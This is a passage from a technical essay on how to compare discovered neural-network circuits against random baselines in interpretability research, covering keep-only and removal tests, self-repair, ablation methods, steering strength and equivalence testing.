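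The check also cannot detect surplus edges. After some extra training, Khadka's policy produced a 390-edge circuit for gendered pronouns that scored 0.99, while ACDC reached 0.94 on the same behaviour with 67 edges. Random subgraphs would almost certainly fail at either size, so both circuits would pass equally well.

The pool from which the random edges are drawn also matters, and Khadka does not specify it. The policy could choose only from 3,000 edges that a gradient-based method had already ranked as the most important. A uniform draw of 480 edges from the whole graph would include only about 45 of these, so its failure would mostly show that the initial ranking was useful. Drawing from the 3,000 candidates would test the policy itself. That baseline would probably be much harder to beat, since Khadka notes that any sufficiently large subset of the candidates reaches the target score.

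Khadka also makes a harder size-matched comparison, against circuits made of the same number of edges from the top of the initial ranking. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of ten behaviours. This is better evidence of what the policy adds than the seven zeros from random subgraphs.

### Retraining the random circuits as well

Ablating the rest of the model gives the circuit's components unfamiliar inputs, which is one objection to any keep-only test. A random circuit might fail for that reason and recover if its components could adjust. *Circuit Condensation* allows a test of this because its method retrains the model as the circuit shrinks.

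Senthil Kumar alternates between removing the least important edges and training a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original predictions through the remaining edges. Kumar re-ranks the edges each round and keeps a cut only if the model retains its task accuracy and general language ability. The study covers all 32 combinations of four behaviours and eight models.

For the control, Senthil Kumar kept an equal number of random edges and trained the added weights for up to 2,000 steps, four times as long as one round of the full method. Two other controls kept edges chosen by importance but reached the final size in fewer cuts, either one or five. The table gives median accuracy, grouped by the number of edges in the final circuit.

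| Edges kept | Combinations | Full method | Five cuts | One cut | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 7 | 0.965 | 0.450 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| 17–200 | 10 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.533 | 0.250 |
| More than 200 | 15 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.823 | 0.479 |

The random edges did not come within 0.05 of the full method in any of the 32 combinations. This amount of retraining therefore cannot turn an arbitrary set of edges into a working circuit.

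The largest contrast, 0.965 against 0.001, is in some ways the least informative. An accuracy of 0.001 is far below guessing on a task with a few possible answers. This is because the missing edges carry signals from a corrupted prompt with a different correct answer, so a circuit that lets almost nothing through will tend to output that other answer. Random selection was not the only reason for failure, since at this size even the edges ranked as most important scored only 0.026 when the method removed everything else at once, without gradual retraining.

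Above 200 edges, random circuits have enough connections to recover part of the behaviour, but they score 0.479, while the circuit made by cutting edges once by importance scores 0.823. Both had the same number of edges and were allowed the same amount of training, so most of this gap must come from the choice of edges.

Senthil Kumar also ran a more tightly controlled test, which replaced each head that feeds the final output with another head from the same layer instead of choosing edges at random. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. A broken path is less likely to explain this drop than it is with random edges, because the replacements sit at the same depth and in the same place in the circuit. However, the added weights were trained with the original heads in place, which puts the replacements at a disadvantage unless they receive their own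 training.

### Comparing circuits over many sizes

At a single size, the random circuits may all score zero or be so large that they perform nearly as well as the full model. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows where it can distinguish discovered circuits from random ones. Researchers can keep the discovered circuit fixed while the random ones grow, as Shi and colleagues did, or use the discovery method to find a new circuit at each size.

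*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, takes the second approach. It ranks every edge by importance, builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size. One of its two summary scores is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark also includes a random control that gives every edge a random importance score, and it averages the control's results over three random rankings.

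The random control scored between 0.68 and 0.75 across 11 model-task pairs. The best-performing version of EAP-IG, which estimates an edge's importance from gradients averaged over several steps, scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

Suppose a circuit recovers none of the behaviour with up to half of the edges, and all of it with every edge. The benchmark joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the area is 0.5 for the lower half and 0.25 for the upper half, or 0.75 in total. The random control's score of 0.68 is close to this. If the smaller random circuits recover nothing, that score means that random circuits with half of the edges recover less than a fifth of the behaviour.

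The random control helps identify methods that fail. Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes, which selects edges by the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input, without any intervention. On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, the method scored 0.84, worse than the random control's 0.74 (lower is better). Without the control, readers could see that this score was weak but not that the ranking was worse than an arbitrary one. On arithmetic in the same model, the method scored 0.18, far better than the control's 0.75.

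However, averaging over sizes means that the quality of a method's small circuits has little effect on its score. Sizes below 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the area, although many published circuits fall in that range. Three random rankings are also a small sample. On a model with a known circuit, the benchmark measures how well a ranking separates the circuit's edges from the rest. Random rankings should average 0.5 on this measure, but these three averaged 0.44.

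The full curve keeps this information. Hsu and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the number of heads and found that their method reached the full model's performance with fewer heads than an earlier gradient-based method, and that circuits found by hand did better than those from either method at the same size.

With a curve, researchers can also fix the score and compare sizes. This avoids the floor at zero, because the random circuits grow until they reach that score. Senthil Kumar measured how many edges different rankings needed to stay within 0.05 of the full graph's accuracy. With the original weights, random rankings needed on average 103 times as many edges as the condensed circuits, and EAP-IG needed 8.1 times as many. Random ranking therefore needed about 13 times as many edges as EAP-IG. When random ranking replaced importance ranking inside the full method, with retraining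 at every round, the final circuits were still a median of 50 times larger, and always at least 2.6 times larger.

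## Tests that remove the circuit

If a circuit carries out a behaviour, removing it should do more damage than removing the same number of random components. Senthil Kumar ran this comparison on the condensed circuits. Removing the IOI circuit cut median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Removing the circuits for induction and docstrings cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 on both tasks, while random removal left it at 0.96 and 0.97. On a grammatical agreement task, removing the circuit lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.22, while random removal lowered it to 0.62.

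Small random sets are as easy to beat in removal tests as in keep-only tests, but for the opposite reason. Removing them does little damage because almost all the rest of the model still works.

### Why removal and keep-only tests disagree

A circuit passes a removal test only if it contains part of every route from input to answer, whereas a keep-only test requires one complete route. Suppose GPT-2 small has two separate routes that each produce a behaviour, and the circuit is one of them. The circuit works well alone, but removing it changes nothing because the other route still produces the behaviour. It therefore scores the same as random sets whose removal also changes nothing.

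Suppose the model has only one route for producing the behaviour, which needs ten particular heads, and a 26-head circuit includes them all. Almost no random set of 26 heads does, so the circuit performs far better than random sets when only the chosen heads are kept. But about 87% of random sets contain at least one of the ten, and removing any one of them breaks the behaviour. Removing a random set therefore usually does as much damage as removing the circuit.

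A circuit that explains very little of a behaviour can also have a larger effect than random circuits of the same size when removed. Suppose a behaviour needs one essential head and any one of several interchangeable components. Removing a circuit made of the essential head and 25 idle heads destroys the behaviour, while removing random sets that lack the essential head has little effect. But the same circuit can't produce the behaviour on its own, because it includes none of the interchangeable components.

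In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a case of heads that are necessary but not sufficient. Zeroing five heads in Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by 60 percentage points. Models performed poorly in preliminary experiments that kept such heads and removed most of the others.

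The backup heads for IOI are the best-documented case of a second route. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main Name Mover Heads, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs prevented this increase and lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

To check whether the backups were reacting to any disturbance, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random three-head sets for the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth, damage and change to the output. They then ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered after a set was removed. A documented backup outranked another head about 94% of the time when the Name Mover Heads were removed, but only 40% of the time when the matched sets were, so the response depends on which heads are missing.

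This compensation is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in many later layers of several models on ordinary text, and the amount varied between attention heads.

Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the discovered circuit from each of four models and repeated the search on what remained. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness. The paper acknowledges that a backup spread over many more edges could still exist.

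Removal and steering can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several components add to a decision score. Copying in a component's value from another prompt shifts the score in proportion to the difference between the two values, while removing the component shifts it in proportion to the current value alone. If the value is 1 on this prompt and 9 on the other, copying has eight times the effect of removal. Copying may then flip the decision even though removing the component does not.

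### The partial necessity test

In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned the removal comparison into a formal test called partial necessity. They measured damage as the distance between the full model's score and the score with the circuit removed, and applied the same binomial test and 90% threshold as for sufficiency.

All four circuits from trained models passed the test when the random circuits came from the complement. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the induction, IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed, but the docstring circuit failed.

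Drawing random edges from outside the circuit tests whether the circuit's edges matter more than the rest. If the edges are drawn from the whole model, the test is whether removing an arbitrary set would do as much damage as removing the circuit. That set may include some of the circuit's own edges, and if one of them is essential, removing the set can do just as much harm. This plausibly explains the docstring result, since the model has only four attention layers and random paths through it will often share edges with the circuit.

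The complement is therefore the easier pool to beat. Failing against the whole model is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because a circuit fails if it beats 95 or fewer of its 100 random circuits. Removing it could still do more damage than removing most of them.

Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter removal test without random circuits. If a circuit performs all the computation for a task, the complement's score on each prompt should be unrelated to the full model's. The induction circuit passed (p = 0.67). The other three failed, so some information about the task remained after they were removed. Passing means only that the test detected no relationship, and the researchers did not measure how often it would miss a real one.

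### When removing everything does less damage

Shi and colleagues then tested how large a random circuit had to be before removing it did more damage than removing the discovered circuit. For IOI and Greater-Than, no size was enough, and even removing the whole model did less damage than removing the discovered circuit.

The explanation is how Shi and colleagues removed signals. For these tasks, they replaced each removed signal with its value on an altered prompt, which had different names for IOI and a first year ending in "01" for Greater-Than. Replacing every signal leaves a complete, working model that answers the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's signals leaves some components processing one prompt and the rest processing the other.

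Removing only the circuit can move the model further from its original answer than removing everything. Removing everything gives the score for the altered IOI prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between them should be near zero. If the full model scores 3.56 on the original prompt, the score moves by about 3.56. Suppose that removing only the circuit leaves components that slightly favour "John", for a score of −0.50. The score has then moved by 4.06, which counts as more damage than removing everything.

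In the Greater-Than task, the altered prompt still leads the model to predict a later year, and many of those years are also correct for the original prompt. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this kind of patching traces only the differences between two prompts. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will not reveal components that detect only that the prompt is about a political leader.

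The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Zeroing more of the model also deletes information that both prompts share, until the model no longer works. As the random circuits grew, the discovered circuit's advantage shrank steadily, as expected.

Shi and colleagues also considered whether the anomaly arises because every edge in these circuits is essential, so that removing any of them does about as much damage as removing them all. But they could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit cannot establish its quality on its own, especially when the removed edges are given values from altered prompts.

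Zero ablation has its own problem, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make precise. They studied neurons that help language models judge whether statements are true, and paired each true statement with a false one. For a neuron with a different value on each statement, they describe any replacement value v by its "dose":

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the current statement and the paired one, and Δ is the paired value minus the current value. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the value from the paired statement.

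Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to delete. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs. Random circuits matched in size and ablated by the same rule can therefore still receive very different doses than the discovered circuit does.

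Ahmad and colleagues use the same scale to challenge the usual account of self-repair. In four models, they measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions of 68 out of 81 components followed a roughly straight line. Of these 68, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main signal more strongly as it grows. In their account, removing the signal also removes opposition that was already present, and no dormant backup switches on. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test behaved this way. The evidence covers only one type of judgement plus IOI, and the gradual response Gong and colleagues saw as they removed more heads fits either account.

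### An audit of attention-head ablation

An experiment can also remove something other than what the researcher intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, by Juli Huang, began with an error in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes the heads together. The program zeroed 64 numbers after this mixing, which deleted part of every head's contribution. To remove one head, it should have zeroed that head's 64 numbers before the mixing.

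Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A random baseline might not expose such an error, because the random sets would go through the same faulty procedure and some slices would still matter more than others.

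The second problem Huang examined was the choice of score. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. On simple addition, the unrelated control task, it got 0.0% right, so accuracy could not fall however much damage a removal did (a floor effect). Floor effects also hide differences between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accuracy after removal was zero for 69 of 75 circuits.

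A floor effect on the control task is particularly misleading because it makes any circuit look specific. If addition accuracy cannot fall any further, removing the heads appears to harm only copying. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can keep falling after accuracy reaches zero.

Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on 100 others. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the held-out prompts, removing one selected head reduced a typical probability for the correct word from about 44% to 29% on average. None of the 1,000 random or 1,000 layer-matched sets had as large an effect, so both rank p-values were 0.001.

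Huang then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The faulty and correct methods again gave completely different top five heads. The table gives the results for both models. The addition figures are the copying figures minus Huang's specificity scores.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy, no heads removed | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Addition accuracy, no heads removed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
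| Fall in copying log-probability, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| The same, random heads from any layer | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| The same, layer-matched random heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Fall in addition log-probability, selected heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| The same, random heads from any layer | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Rank p-value for greater harm to copying than addition | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the selected heads harmed addition about two thirds as much as it harmed copying, and about 15 times as much as removing random heads did. Measuring accuracy would have shown no harm to addition. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, removing the selected heads again harmed copying more than removing either kind of random set, but the p-value for specificity rose from 0.078 to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, most of the harm was specific to copying.

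Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so evaluating thousands of random sets took almost no extra computation. But this method cannot detect self-repair among the five heads or damage that appears only when several are removed together. Huang also used only zero ablation and a single split of the prompts.

### Targeted and generic damage

Some components are necessary for nearly everything a model does. Bair and colleagues found a few such "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers. Zeroing one head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on general benchmarks. The model began to repeat itself, and answered every programming problem in one test with the same function for checking prime numbers. Zeroing the five heads selected for maths lowered accuracy by 41 points on GSM8K and one point on the general benchmarks.

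A random baseline on the target task alone cannot distinguish a circuit specific to that task from one containing universal heads, which matter across tasks. Bair and colleagues list three universal heads among the model's 1,024, so a random set of five includes at least one only about 1.5% of the time. Removing a "maths circuit" of one universal head and four idle ones would therefore damage maths more than removing most random sets. A comparison with random removal also needs a measure of damage on other tasks.

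Suppose a model scores 90% on a target task and on each of two unrelated tasks, and guessing would score near zero on all three. Researchers remove two ten-head circuits, one at a time, and then do the same with 100 random sets of ten heads. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Target task | Mean of the two other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 40 | 40 | 0 |
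| Circuit B | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Random sets, mean | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Random sets, highest value in each column | 15 | 14 | 8 |

Removing either circuit harms the target task more than removing any of the 100 random sets, which gives each circuit a rank p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But removing Circuit A does equal harm to other tasks. If the random sets' differences between target harm and other harm are spread evenly around zero, about half of the sets are at least as specific as Circuit A, and its p-value for specificity is about 0.5. Circuit B's is again about 0.01, so only Circuit B has evidence of a special connection to the target task.

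The subtraction is fair here because accuracy on each task can drop by the same amount before it reaches chance. If a two-choice task started at 60% accuracy, it could drop only ten percentage points, so researchers would have to rescale the losses or use a continuous score.

Li and Subramani found many circuits like Circuit A. They studied six tasks in five models and compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components from outside it, matched in number and in the mix of heads and MLPs. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage. They also tested each task by removing the circuits found for the other five. When they used EAP-IG to find the circuits, removing a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second discovery method, the gap was 5.4 points.

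The circuits overlapped heavily, mainly because they shared many MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLPs. Removing so many MLPs may push accuracy on several tasks to its floor, which would hide some specificity. But when Li and Subramani removed only the components unique to one task's circuit, accuracy generally fell as much on the other tasks as on that one. The exception was addition, where removing the unique components eliminated 95% of the accuracy, compared with 25% on other tasks.

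Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but few of those neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

Other studies measure generic damage differently. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removes parameters proportionally across layers, to avoid destroying one critical layer, and compares the result with random removal. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* adds control sets of heads chosen because removing them should be disruptive. Gong and colleagues measure how much the model's predictions on unrelated text change. The KL divergence was 0.14 when they removed the Name Mover Heads and the eight backups their method selected, and 0.24 when they removed the Name Mover Heads and eight random heads.

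Xu measures general damage by the model's loss on general text, where higher is worse. Partway through training, removing the four selected first-layer heads cut accuracy at recalling the code word from 98% to 40% and raised the loss from 3.47 to 3.57. Removing either of two control sets of four first-layer heads again left accuracy unchanged, but raised the loss to 3.51. Removing the selected heads therefore raised the loss more than twice as much as removing a control set, but much less than removing all 16 heads in the layer, which raised it by 0.63.

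## When a discovered circuit does no better than random ones

The same attention heads can perform the same as random heads on one test and much better than them on another. Md Abdul Kadir and Daniel Sonntag found this in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* Two earlier groups had ranked heads in such models by their attention to the relevant part of an image. One group tested its top heads by steering and the other by removal, so their claims were hard to compare.

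Kadir and Sonntag took the choices that separated the two methods and tried every combination:

- The question either gives a position, such as the third panel from the left, or names an object, such as a truck.
- The researchers measure attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
- The images are strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

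This gives 12 rankings. The top 100 heads of each ranking, about 9% of the model's heads, form one discovered set.

In the steering test, the model sees a grid of four photographs, and each answer option belongs to one of them. The score measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes when the researchers force the 100 heads to attend to the right photograph instead of a wrong one.

In the masking test, a form of removal test, the researchers block the heads from attending to the image while the model picks one of four labels for a photograph. The score is the fall in the probability of the correct label, minus the fall when the photograph shows none of the four.

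Kadir and Sonntag compared each discovered set with 20 layer-matched random sets. For two of the discovered sets, they used 250 random sets in the masking test instead. The table shows four of the 12 discovered sets.

| Discovered set | Steering score | Random mean | Random sets beaten | Masking score | Random mean | Random sets beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, question tokens, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 18 of 20 | 0.116 | 0.002 | 250 of 250 |
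| Object, question tokens, photographs | 0.148 | 0.147 | 12 of 20 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 250 of 250 |
| Position, last token, comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | 12 of 20 | −0.009 | −0.002 | 0 of 20 |
| Object, last token, comics | −0.303 | 0.303 | 0 of 20 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 13 of 20 |

None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than its random sets. The lowest rank p-value was 0.14, and individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. On masking, however, the first two sets in the table scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above their random sets. General disruption does not explain those high scores, because five sets of heads that the researchers chose for their potential to disrupt the model scored at most 0.025.

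Kadir and Sonntag repeated both tests on 120 new image grids, with 100 random sets for each discovered set. Again, no discovered set did significantly better than the random sets on steering (p from 0.16 to 0.99). On masking, all eight sets chosen by attention from the question or the answer beat every random set.

When the random sets also matched the discovered heads' attention to images, however, four of the 12 discovered sets beat all 20 random sets on steering. If the 12 comparisons were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. But the discovered sets share many heads, so the four results may amount to only one or two independent ones.

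The GPT-2 small heads in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* show the same split. Ablating them damaged copying clearly more than ablating random sets of heads of the same size, but the damage was not clearly more specific to copying.

A tie can have several causes, and most of them have a check that can confirm them or rule them out.

### An intervention that is too strong

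A strong intervention can hide the differences between heads. Kadir and Sonntag steered heads by adding 10,000 to their attention logits (the numbers that set a head's attention) for the chosen photograph and subtracting 10,000 from those for the rest of the image. Attention depends exponentially on the logits, so each steered head attends almost entirely to the chosen photograph.

The check is to repeat the test at lower strengths. Kadir and Sonntag did this in a pilot with 200 items and five random sets for each discovered set. The table gives the steering scores for the two discovered sets that had done better than random sets on masking, with the range of the random scores in brackets.

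| Strength | Comics set | Its random sets | Photograph set | Its random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.869 | −0.103 (−0.279 to 0.029) | 0.789 | 0.204 (−0.059 to 0.347) |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.004 (−0.241 to 0.221) | 0.396 | 0.270 (0.087 to 0.558) |
| 100 | 0.266 | −0.001 (−0.214 to 0.218) | 0.273 | 0.226 (0.081 to 0.517) |

At a strength of 3, both discovered sets steer very well and beat all their random sets by a wide margin. As the strength rises, the discovered sets lose most of their effect, while the random averages hardly change. The tie at full strength therefore seems to occur because strong steering makes the discovered heads less effective. With only five random sets, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, so the pilot is only suggestive. A third set also beat its random sets at a strength of 3, but a fourth did not.

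Strong steering does not always produce a tie between discovered and random heads. Das used the same strength on Ultravox, where the discovered heads still far outperformed layer-matched ones. But steering there also changed more than Das intended. A strength of 5 was already enough for 98.7% accuracy, yet only 17% of the attention that the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. The rest came from the text of the prompt and from an early position where heads place spare attention. At a strength of 2, 82% came from the other speakers.

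### A selection that found nothing specific

The search may have picked heads that have no special role. Repeating the search on new data does not test this, because a search can reliably find the same irrelevant heads. When Kadir and Sonntag split their data in half, searches on the two halves shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The overlap was this high both for sets that tied with random ones on both tests and for sets that beat them on masking.

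A useful check is whether the selection score still distinguishes between heads at the cut-off. *RealControlBench* (2026) examines a steering method that trains a simple classifier on each head's output and selects the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. On one task, 650 heads had perfect classifiers, so the choice of 48 depended on how the software broke ties. Steering the chosen heads succeeded 0.0% of the time. A baseline of 48 random heads from the same 650 would have been another arbitrary selection.

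Another check is to test the units selected for one task on a different task. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which covers 11 language models and five vision-language models. It is one of the broadest published cases of selected units doing no better than random ones. They borrowed a method from neuroscience for locating brain regions. To find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), they compared each unit's activity on ten stories about false beliefs with its activity on ten stories about outdated photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic.

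Jamaa and colleagues then zeroed the 1% of units with the strongest response and measured accuracy on three benchmarks for each ability. As controls, they zeroed the 1% with the weakest response and 15 random selections of the same size. Zeroing the strongest units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing random ones on any of the six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the weakest units reduced accuracy significantly more than zeroing either the strongest or random units.

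On all three benchmarks, removing the mathematics units harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. This suggests that the selection was faulty. If the selection had worked and the test had only been noisy, removing the theory-of-mind units should still have tended to harm theory-of-mind performance more.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about theory-of-mind units from ablations in 20 models, but its control is the least active set of units rather than a random set. The two controls are not interchangeable, because removing the least active units sometimes did more damage than removing random ones in the study by Jamaa and colleagues.

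### A score that cannot separate good from bad

If a test hardly responds to any intervention, all sets of heads will score about the same on it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tried to improve a model's reasoning by steering a few attention heads. On 512 problems, heads chosen for how well they separated examples along the steering direction had no consistent advantage over random heads, but reversing the direction made no consistent difference either. When steering in opposite directions gives similar results, the intervention probably hasn't reliably affected the behaviour, so the tie is little evidence about which heads matter.

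The check is to run a positive control, an intervention the researcher already knows will change the score. Kadir and Sonntag's steering test passes a rough version of this check, because their random sets moved the score far in both directions.

A test can also be so easy that random parts do well on it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a case for features. The researchers froze part of each autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. On a test that predicts a concept from five features, these half-random versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. The trained part can adapt to the random part, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

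### Large circuits and shared heads

Random circuits are also hard to beat when the discovered circuit is a large share of the model, because random circuits of that size contain many of the same components. The six-head circuit in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* comes from only 16 heads, and eight of 200 random sets scored at least as well.

The researchers interpret this as a sign of redundancy, but overlap could also explain it. A random set of six heads shares 2.25 heads with the discovered circuit on average, and about 9% of all such sets share at least four. The eight sets that matched the circuit could all overlap heavily with it. One head alone reaches an AUC of 0.868, almost the same as the average for random sets of six, and 37.5% of random sets contain it.

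The researchers could separate the two explanations by testing every set of six that has no overlap with the discovered circuit. There are only 210 such sets, so this would take about as much compute as their original 200 draws. If several scored 0.95, the network would have genuine alternatives to the discovered circuit. If none did, overlap would be the better explanation.

In larger models, researchers can exclude the discovered heads from the pool and repeat the test with smaller circuits. Kadir and Sonntag did both. With only 20 heads per set, the two sets that had outperformed random ones on masking did so again and still performed about the same as random ones on steering, so neither size nor overlap explains their result.

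### Failing to beat random circuits is not matching them

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two things are equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that such a result is consistent with both real equivalence and a lack of data.

Two of Kadir and Sonntag's sets show the difference between a result that isn't significant and a tie. On the new image grids, the set for object questions about comics beat 85 of its 100 random sets on steering. That isn't significant, but the set probably beats between 77% and 91% of all random sets of its kind (90% confidence interval). The set for position questions about photographs (with attention from the last token) is closer to an ordinary tie. It beat 54 of its 100 random sets, which also isn't significant, and probably beats between 45% and 63% of all such sets (90% confidence interval).

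The original 20 draws were even less conclusive. The comics set beat 18 of them, which is compatible with its beating anywhere from 72% to 98% of all such random sets. That range is too wide to tell whether the set was mildly above average or close to the best.

To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard method. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes a margin δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference Δ is at least that large:

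H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H₁: |Δ| < δ

The researcher can reject H₀ and claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −δ and δ.

In the first table, one discovered set scores 0.148 on steering, and its 20 random sets average 0.147. The random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the 90% interval for the gap between the discovered set's score and the random average runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.11. The result rules out only gaps larger than about 0.11 in either direction. Showing that the gap is smaller than 0.05 would take about 120 random sets, even if the measured gap stayed at zero.

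When random scores vary this much, the average is also a poor standard, because most random sets are themselves far from it. The share of random sets that the circuit beats is easier to interpret. A researcher might decide in advance that a circuit has no important advantage if it beats fewer than 75% of random circuits, and then require the upper end of the 90% interval to be below 75%. The set for position questions passes this test, with an upper end of 63%, and the comics set fails it. (Failing does not prove that the search worked, since one random circuit in four also beats more than 75% of the others.)

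The 75% figure is only an illustration, and a real margin needs a justification. For example, *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of control models with two output modules, uses a margin of 2%. In cases where the true effect must be zero, noise alone could produce apparent effects of up to 1.44% of the maximum, so the margin is set above that level. It is also below 5.93%, the weakest effect that the study treats as real.

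Circuit researchers could set a margin in a similar way. They could run the comparison on random circuits to see how large an advantage arises by chance, and on models with a known circuit, such as those Gupta and colleagues built, to see how large an advantage a real circuit has. The same study also divides each effect by the largest effect the system could show. Without that step, an insensitive test would make every difference look negligible.

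Some researchers instead calculate from the data the smallest equivalence margin that would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this openly so that readers can judge whether the remaining difference matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that such a margin only rules out effects of at least that size and does not establish equivalence. In one of its comparisons, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but the data could exclude only effects beyond ±0.43, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

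*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also gives a quick check of whether a study could have detected a difference. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Jamaa and colleagues tested significance using differences across models. With 11 models, they could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.8 standard deviations of those differences, and with five models, about 1.3. So they could have missed a moderate advantage for the selected units. This weakness does not affect the more troubling results, in which the wrong units did more damage than the right ones.

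### What a tie removes from the claim

A tie with random circuits removes the evidence for localisation, the claim that a behaviour depends on these components more than on others like them. One of the groups whose methods Kadir and Sonntag combined had reported that a model followed the comic panel it was steered towards in 83.1% of its answers. Ties with random heads do not change that figure, and anyone who only wants to control the model can still use the discovered heads. But the figure no longer supports the idea that steering works because the discovered heads normally link a question to the right part of the image.

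A tie is not evidence that the circuit is wrong. The model may rely on exactly these heads even though the test cannot show it. That is plausible for the two sets that beat random heads on the masking test, since there is separate evidence that the model needs them. For the sets chosen by attention from the last token, neither test gives a reason to prefer them to random heads in this model, and the only remaining evidence is the attention pattern used to find them.

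If a discovered circuit ties only with layer-matched random sets, a claim that its layers matter may still hold. Kadir and Sonntag's steering results do not support even that claim, because random sets from any layer scored about as well as layer-matched ones.

### The reply that many circuits would do

Defenders of a circuit that does no better than random ones can reply that the network contains many circuits able to do the task, and that random draws succeed because they include some of the others. The discovered circuit would then still be a real mechanism, and the researchers' description of it could still be correct.

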